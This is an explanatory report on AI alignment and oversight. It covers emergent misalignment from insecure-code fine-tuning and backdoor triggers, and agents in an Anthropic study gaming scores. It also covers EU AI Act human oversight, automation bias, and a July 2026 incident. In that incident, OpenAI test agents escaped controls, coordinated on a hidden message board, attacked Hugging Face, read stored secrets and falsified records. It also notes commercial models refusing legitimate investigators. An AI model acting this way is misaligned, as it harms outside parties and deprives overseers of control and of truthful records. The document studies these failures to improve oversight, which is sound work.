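Researchers first reported the best-known case in February 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the peer-reviewed account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security hole, such as a file-copying function that lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers contained no comments or explanation. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time, as anyone would have expected.

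The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer, but the fine-tuned version did so 20% of the time. It suggested a hitman to a woman fed up with her husband, and in other answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, but the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

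They compared these models with three others:

- models trained on secure code;
- models trained to stop refusing harmful requests;
- models trained on the same insecure code, but in answer to users who asked for it, for example for teaching.

None of them became similarly misaligned. Since the models in the last group learned to write the same code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training data imply. An assistant appears malicious if it adds a security hole to a program without telling its user, but not if it supplies the hole for a lesson. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals might have thought they were safe.

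The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the format of the questions. In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue number sequences. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned models on the resulting 14,927 sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. These models gave misaligned answers more often when the format of a question was closer to that of the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in Python code also raised the rate in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected.

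The follow-up study *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the team surveyed experts before publishing the original result, and that their answers showed it was highly unexpected.

A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* questioned the size of the effect, pointing out that an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only 4–5% of the time on both the main questions and a preregistered set. The follow-up study measured 6%. The commenter argued that the higher figures depended on hand-picked questions or on formats that resembled the training data. This is a fair objection to treating 20% or 50% as the rate at which such a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and Betley and colleagues themselves say that their tests may not predict practical harm. Still, even 5% is a lot for an unintended effect.

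### Looking for the cause inside the model

Betley and colleagues concluded that the problem could not be solved by stopping training after a model had learned the task but before it became misaligned. They tested an open Qwen coding model after every ten steps of training. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to diverge from those trained on secure code in how likely they were to choose misaligned answers, while their performance on the coding task kept improving. They also found the effect in a model that had never been trained to be a helpful assistant, so such training can't be the sole cause.

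Several groups studied the models' internal activity in 2025, and Betley and colleagues summarise their findings. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature they called a "toxic persona", which then became active in response to questions unrelated to code. Soligo and colleagues found a "misalignment direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could remove to reduce misaligned behaviour. Chen, Arditi and colleagues could raise or lower misalignment by adding or subtracting similar patterns, which they called persona vectors.

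Developers had assumed that examples of bad code would teach a model only to write bad code. These findings support a better predictive model of training: if the same features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, examples of one kind can strengthen them all. The findings also made new interventions possible, such as suppressing the relevant activity during fine-tuning, which substantially reduced misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure for misalignment to appear, and that further training on a small number of harmless examples reduced it, even when those examples came from another field. However, Betley and colleagues regard the cause as an open question.

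### Inoculation prompting

If implied intent matters, developers may be able to change what a model learns by changing the instructions that accompany the examples. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to the training examples and omits it when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the models showed no emergent misalignment with no system prompt or with one that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

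However, the models had still learned to misbehave. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even the harmless prompt "You write secure code" had an effect. A developer who expected only malicious instructions to bring the misalignment back would have made another wrong prediction.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose the training data reward an 80% level of bad behaviour. A model that starts at 5% has to change a great deal to match them. If an instruction has already raised the model to 75%, training has little left to change, so less carries over once the instruction is gone. This implies that instructions which elicit more bad behaviour before training should protect the model better, and the paper's experiments supported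 this. Developers can therefore compare many instructions with little compute before training.

The method depends on finding an instruction that elicits the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts in its experiments on emergent misalignment often failed to do this, possibly because the untrained models refused. The experimenters tried ten rewordings and found that "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked best.

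### How well people and tools predict side effects

Developers can already predict the intended effect of fine-tuning quite accurately. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a predictor from more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model. The predictor uses a description of the dataset and the results of a short trial run. On 370 further runs, 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 percentage points of the actual score on the task.

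Side effects are much harder to predict. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The team showed a sample of 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets caused several behaviours.

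OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials. But 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right about two-thirds of the time, slightly more often than the researchers. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for chance. Many of these datasets came from a search for surprising ones, so people might do better with ordinary training data.

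In a different task, from *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster sees a dataset, a description of a model and a type of failure, such as deception, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure significantly more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. The test used datasets that were new to the forecaster and models more capable than any it had learned from.

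| Forecaster | Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | Name a side effect of a dataset | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Name a side effect of a dataset | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Say whether a given failure will emerge | 48.8% | 50% |
| Chen, Lee and colleagues' system | Say whether a given failure will emerge | 69.7% | 50% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores are compatible because the tasks were different. To name a side effect, it could choose whichever of the eight behaviours seemed most likely, while the other task required it to judge whether a particular failure would pass a threshold in a particular model. Models that had to forecast how training would affect them did no better, ranking the cases slightly worse than chance.

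The system in the last row uses a simple statistical formula to turn four numbers into a probability. For the first, an AI agent reads the dataset and rates how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question. The second is the agent's highest rating for any failure, a measure of how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. The other two are how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. In practice the forecast depends almost entirely on the measure of breadth. Chen, Lee and colleagues based that measure on the finding that a broad persona drives emergent misalignment, so research into the cause has already improved the forecasts.

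Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula did, but its probabilities were poor. About 22% of the failures in the test emerged, and predicting 22% for every case would have produced a lower error, by the usual measure, than the model's probabilities did.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model to follow one value changes how far it follows others. They fine-tuned four models on single values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, and tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They then tried to predict the changes from how similar the values were. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 would mean a perfect ranking).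 Similarity between the patterns of activity inside a model as it applied the values did better, at 0.45, though the best achievable figure was about 0.89. Developers will therefore learn very little about whether training on one value will shift another by comparing what the two mean in English.

### Trying instead of predicting

A controller can learn an uncertain gain if the gain stays the same for long enough. Quick feedback can also replace prediction entirely, as it does in the thermostat. Developers may be able to do something similar by training many versions of a model, measuring each one and keeping the best.

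In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. They could see one another's results but not the test questions, and a monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model.

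Each method was scored on what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so agents had to improve the model on every benchmark. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were disqualified.

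For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation. The held-out tests matter because the agents scored about 150 methods for each failure. If none of them had any effect and the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best method would still appear to improve the score by about 5 points.

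The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. For all seven failures in the comparison, the agents found a better method than the humans did, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, so the study was largely comparing predicting what would work with finding out by trial. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

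The agents still relied on some prediction, because someone has to decide what to try. They closed 29.4% of the gap in a sycophancy run with the literature review and 20.7% in a run without it, although the researchers compared only one run of each kind.

In a further experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65% with about 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. Both scores cover only the ten failures the agents were working to reduce.

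### Failures that trials can't catch

Trial and measurement works only for failures that developers can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents have no target to optimize for when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but it will occur about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. Other failures may appear only in tasks that take days, which makes each trial slow and expensive.

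A measurement can also mislead when the score is a proxy for something else. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

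Developers also have to predict where to look for side effects. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so testing them without the trigger would not have revealed the misalignment. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the data first may help. Ye and colleagues found that 72% of their datasets had the same side effect on all five other models, but only 53% of the most surprising datasets did. A trial on a smaller model would also have missed emergent misalignment if that model was too weak to show it.

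The other condition is that mistakes must be reversible. In the laboratory, developers can usually reverse them by restoring a saved copy of the old weights. After release, restoring the old weights doesn't undo what the model has already done, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic learned only after deploying Claude Opus 4.7 that a set of business-skills training data had made the model more dishonest. The company used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8, but this couldn't help people who had already relied on a dishonest answer. Even a trial can do lasting harm if the model has access to real systems.

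Forecasts are most useful where these conditions fail, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace testing. Chen, Lee and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real training dataset. This reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions in most cases, but in open-ended audits of GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest a more modest use: using a forecaster to flag risky data before training and to help developers decide which failures to test for first.

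## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some failures appear only after release, so people who use an AI system may have to notice and correct them while it is running. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require this for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. It requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people usually work for a deployer, an organisation that uses the system.

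### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the Act requires that human oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

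| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Understanding |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Understanding |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Understanding |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Intervening |
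| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state | Intervening |

Clause (a) covers how the system responds (its capacities and limitations) and its present state, which overseers monitor. It also involves intervention, because addressing an anomaly takes more than understanding it. Clause (b) is unusual because it concerns a weakness of the overseer, not the system. Clauses (d) and (e) give overseers several responses, which they need because of requisite variety, since a stop button can prevent a wrong decision but can't produce the right one.

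Some AI systems can reach a "safe state" much more easily than others. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid points out that a self-driving car may need only a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may have to keep operating for days to reach port. He argues that when people have no time to intervene, they exercise control by deciding whether to deploy the system, and they need stronger evidence beforehand that it is safe.

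Providers don't yet have to comply with Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and whose design never changes significantly might never have to meet Article 14.

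### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if they meet four conditions.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for assessing university applications may need only to overrule its recommendations and report problems to the provider. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button does nothing when pressed, or if the organisation ignores their decisions. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". A button that halts an entire production line is a real option, even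 if nobody would want to press it without good reason.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which risks are imminent, which interventions are available and what each would do. An overseer lacks it if, for example, they have only a few seconds to respond to a warning and can't find out what is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. An overseer who sees only an applicant's credit score can't tell that the income on the form is missing a zero.

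**Self-control** is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles lacks it if the work is too dull for any normal person to stay focused, or if they are badly short of sleep.

**Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings for applicants of colour lacks them. In more ordinary cases, a manager may have to keep hiring fair but also invite only the candidates who look strongest, or an overseer may let a doubtful output stand because overruling it means writing a report.

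Lack of self-control can look like lack of knowledge, because an overseer whose mind has wandered doesn't know what the vehicles are doing. Sterz and colleagues accept that the conditions may fail together. But suppose that an overseer sees a robot arm moving towards a colleague, knows that the button will stop it, and freezes. The button works and the overseer knows everything relevant, so neither a better button nor a clearer display would have helped. (Carey and Everitt's vigilance leaves no room for this case, since a vigilant person by definition makes the request.)

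Intentions don't reduce to power and knowledge either, because giving the racist overseer more of both would make admissions less fair. The overseer has a lot of control over the admissions system but uses it for a purpose the university rejects. To the university, the overseer is part of the system it has to control, much like a driver in the delivery company. The university therefore needs interventions and foresight for its overseers too, including audits to find out what they are doing and the ability to replace them.

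Article 14 barely addresses intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that the law regulates what people do, not why they do it, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply. They connect clauses (d) and (e) with causal power and self-control, clauses (a) and (c) with epistemic access, and clause (b) with both epistemic access and self-control. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

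Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a company can't fairly blame an overseer for an accident if the stop button never worked.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a reviewer notices a fault with probability 0.8. Having noticed it, they pick the right remedy with probability 0.9, and the right remedy works in time with probability 0.95. These numbers are only for illustration. The chance that the reviewer prevents the harm is

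0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

Each step is fairly reliable, yet almost a third of the faults get through. Perfecting a single step would help to different degrees.

| Improvement | Chance of preventing the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| The reviewer notices every fault | 86% |
| The reviewer always picks the right remedy | 76% |
| The right remedy always works in time | 72% |

Now suppose the stop button is so unreliable that the right remedy works in time in only 2% of cases. The overall chance falls to 1.4%. Training the reviewer to notice every fault and always pick the right remedy would raise it only to 2%, while repairing the button would bring it back to 68%. Improving a step raises the overall chance by the size of the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of the other steps, so the gain is tiny when any of those probabilities is close to zero. The same holds if the button works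 but the reviewer notices only 2% of faults.

The multiplication is exact here because each probability applies only to cases that got through the previous step. If an organisation instead measures each step separately across all faults, multiplying the results assumes that the steps are independent, for instance that the faults people notice are no easier to fix than the ones they miss. With probabilities this high, the assumption matters little, because the true chance must be between 65% and 80% however the steps are related. If each probability were 0.5, the product would be 12.5%, but the true chance could be anything from zero to 50%.

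Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two people's mistakes are independent. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if the same blurred photographs mislead both of them every time, the figure stays at 20%. McDermid similarly argues that overseers need sources of information other than the AI system, because otherwise they may end up clicking "OK" to whatever it proposes.

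### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions and discount evidence against them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

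*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the most detailed figures. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

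| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who is given a wrong suggestion has to reject it and work out the correct answer to choose the right category. The last column therefore corresponds roughly to the first two steps of the calculation, which together had a probability of 72%. If the remedy still had a 95% chance of working in time, the overall chance would be 19% for the least experienced group and 43% for the most experienced.

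These figures don't transfer directly to hospitals, because there was no real AI product and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A more accurate system might make the bias worse, since Sterz and colleagues report that it is especially likely with reliable systems, when people can reasonably turn their attention to other work. More accurate AI can still leave fewer errors in total. If a system is wrong 30% of the time and people correct 45% of its errors, about 16.5% of its outputs end up wrong. If another is wrong 5% of the time and people correct only 20% of its errors, 4% end up wrong.

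A simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that they were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations of an AI's decisions don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A provider that adds explanations to comply with clause (c) could therefore make the problem in clause (b) worse.

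A randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* had more encouraging results. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of the responses of a language model called AMIE. The researchers say that cardiologists who oversaw the model identified most of its hallucinations, and that the combination led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% includes only responses in which cardiologists reported a hallucination, so it doesn't measure how many they missed. Some hallucinations were easy to check, such as a claim about a heart scan that wasn't in the scan report. This may help explain why oversight worked better here than with the mammograms.

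People can also trust an AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A reviewer who often overrules a system is therefore not necessarily a good overseer.

It isn't clear what would help overseers most. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that giving them useful assistance is not straightforward. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on examples of a system's errors. They also cite evidence that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters the influence of the AI's answer, although it makes them like the system less. There is little evidence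 from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

### Making a decision and correcting one

The experiments required people to give an answer. Article 14 also covers people who watch a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these roles differ in kind. In a constitutive role, the person is a necessary part of the decision, like a loan officer who must sign every loan. In a corrective role, the system decides by default and the person can change or block the result, like an officer who has an hour to veto loans the system has approved. Baum and Laux compare the first officer to a gate and the second to a switch.

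If loan officers stop reviewing applications, a bank that requires their signature makes no loans, while a bank that only gives them time to veto makes all of them. The corrective role, in which the officer can only veto, therefore depends heavily on attention. But a required signature doesn't ensure that the officer has read the application, and approving every application unread has the same effect as never using the veto.

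Baum and Laux therefore hold that a person can take part in a decision without overseeing it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", which people usually take to require a person in a constitutive role. Someone who approves every output without checking it may seem to satisfy that wording. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone in a corrective role who is also prepared and able to reduce risks substantially by monitoring the system and intervening. They think good oversight of this kind may protect people better than a formal signature.

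Article 14 doesn't divide so neatly. Its requirement that two people confirm a biometric identification is a gate, because nobody may act on the identification without their confirmation. Baum and Laux say they don't intend to define the Act's terms.

Baum and Laux also distinguish corrective roles by timing. An overseer can intervene while a decision is pending, review past decisions and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance and revise them later. For example, a driver can't correct an emergency brake as it acts, but may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to review. Setting these limits takes more foresight, because the overseer has to choose them before seeing the cases they will affect.

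The same employee may run a process and be responsible for spotting its faults. This can create conflicts of interest and make the employee less critical of the system. Even a separate overseer can lose their independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and who, after long use, has adopted the system's criteria for danger. The clinician can still overrule the system, but may miss the same dangers it does. Baum and Laux recommend having someone at another level of the organisation review the overall pattern of decisions, and designing systems to flag where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

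### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm that there is a stop button and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but the radiologists who accepted most of the wrong suggestions could have passed the same checks.

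The alternative is to test overseers at work, by measuring whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and overrule the system correctly. Such tests are expensive and require expertise in experiments with people. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as the AI or the staff change. The tests cost more when errors are rare. An auditor needs roughly 60 errors to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If the system makes one error in 100 cases, finding 60 errors takes about 6,000 cases, and somebody has to know which outputs were wrong.

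Langer and colleagues point out that there may be no agreed list of unfair decisions for overseers to catch, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all at once. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an organisation can justify it afterwards. Standards bodies were still working on such standards when Langer and colleagues wrote, and the 2026 amendment acknowledges that the work is late.

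Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. An auditor could make the experiments cheaper by planting errors among the real cases. But overseers would see more errors than usual and might become more careful.

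## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: what staff could do and what they knew

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had alarms, staff on call to answer them and the ability to stop its tests, but it did not identify the agents as its own until 20 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

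### Safety as a control loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's work on industrial safety, treats accidents like this one as failures of control. A controller takes control actions, receives feedback and interprets it using a process model, its picture of the system's current state and how the system responds. An accident can happen even when every component works, as when the batch reactor overheated.

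An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to them. The next step is to draw the control structure, showing who acts on what and what feedback they get. The analyst then looks for control actions that could be unsafe and asks what would cause them. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller doesn't take it when it is needed;
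- the controller takes it when it isn't needed;
- it comes too early or too late;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this to people who operate a system containing an AI, and examines how the AI could make each part of the control loop fail. In one example, the operators have a kill switch and assume that the AI shares its designers' goals, but it has other goals and obeys only when obeying doesn't interfere with them. The paper classes this as a failure of the operators' process model, because they are wrong about how the AI will respond. It also suggests that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to avoid, since an AI can act much faster than the people controlling it.

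The paper analyzes only one simple loop, in which people control a system already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and layers of management, both of which OpenAI had. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, includes the layers of management. Its question is how well each level, from the monitoring system up to company leadership and regulators, can sense, understand, decide and act.

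### What staff saw and did

The fullest account of the staff's side is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not reported | Not reported |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | The run didn't have to stop | Let it continue |
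| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service | The service needed repairs | Took it offline, revoked credentials, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI's own data might be affected | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | A test was behaving unexpectedly, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
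| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut network access |

On 27 June, the on-call staff could have intervened, and they considered doing so. They also knew a good deal about the system's state, since they had traced the alarm to a particular test and found the message board. In STPA's terms, they did not provide a needed control action, even though they had the feedback that showed it was needed. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons. They may have failed to predict where the agents' behaviour would lead, or they may have foreseen some danger and thought the test was worth it. The report's plan to set out which behaviours require escalation, and who has the right to pause a test, suggests that neither was clear enough at the time.

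Information about the message board also did not reach the people who could have used it to delay the restart. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that it existed or understand why it mattered.

The restart on 7 July ended the intervention too soon. Taking the service offline was a strong measure that worked while it lasted. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found, but others remained, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to look for other weaknesses or to find out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)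 also reports.

### Two companies, each with half of what they needed

OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between the restart and 19 July, so its staff apparently had no reason to step in during the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could shut out the intruding AI systems but could not switch them off, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could have switched them off but didn't know that they were attacking anyone.

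Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July contained part of the information OpenAI was missing, but OpenAI staff read it as news about a supplier. The two investigations were not connected until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Without that exchange, OpenAI might have treated its internal incident as separate for longer.

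Safeguards on other AI systems hindered the investigation. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open Chinese model on its own machines to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. The refusals are an example of STPA's second kind of unsafe action, a restriction applied where it wasn't needed.

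### Stopping late and stopping everything

A monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Stopping the tests was the right action but came too late to prevent this. Responders needed some of that time to find out what the alarm meant, so better information could have let them stop the tests sooner. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards could also have led to an earlier stop, without better information, but it would have meant interrupting harmless tests as well.

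Stopping one test was also easier than stopping every copy of the models involved. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models that drove the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had since found. Staff can stop only the models they know are running. In late August, OpenAI was still developing tools that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by type of test or agent.

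In the 2025 paper's example, the kill switch fails because the AI has a reason to disobey. OpenAI had difficulty at earlier steps: deciding to use the switch and finding everything OpenAI needed to act on. These difficulties don't show that the agents would have accepted a shutdown they expected.

### What the investigations could not establish

Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how good its own investigation was. They had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report,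 but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

Their evidence about the agents has gaps too. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and left much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications they saw were minor, but people who oversee agents depend on such records for feedback. *Engineering a Safer World* gives falsified logs as an example of how a company can lose track of what its AI is doing.

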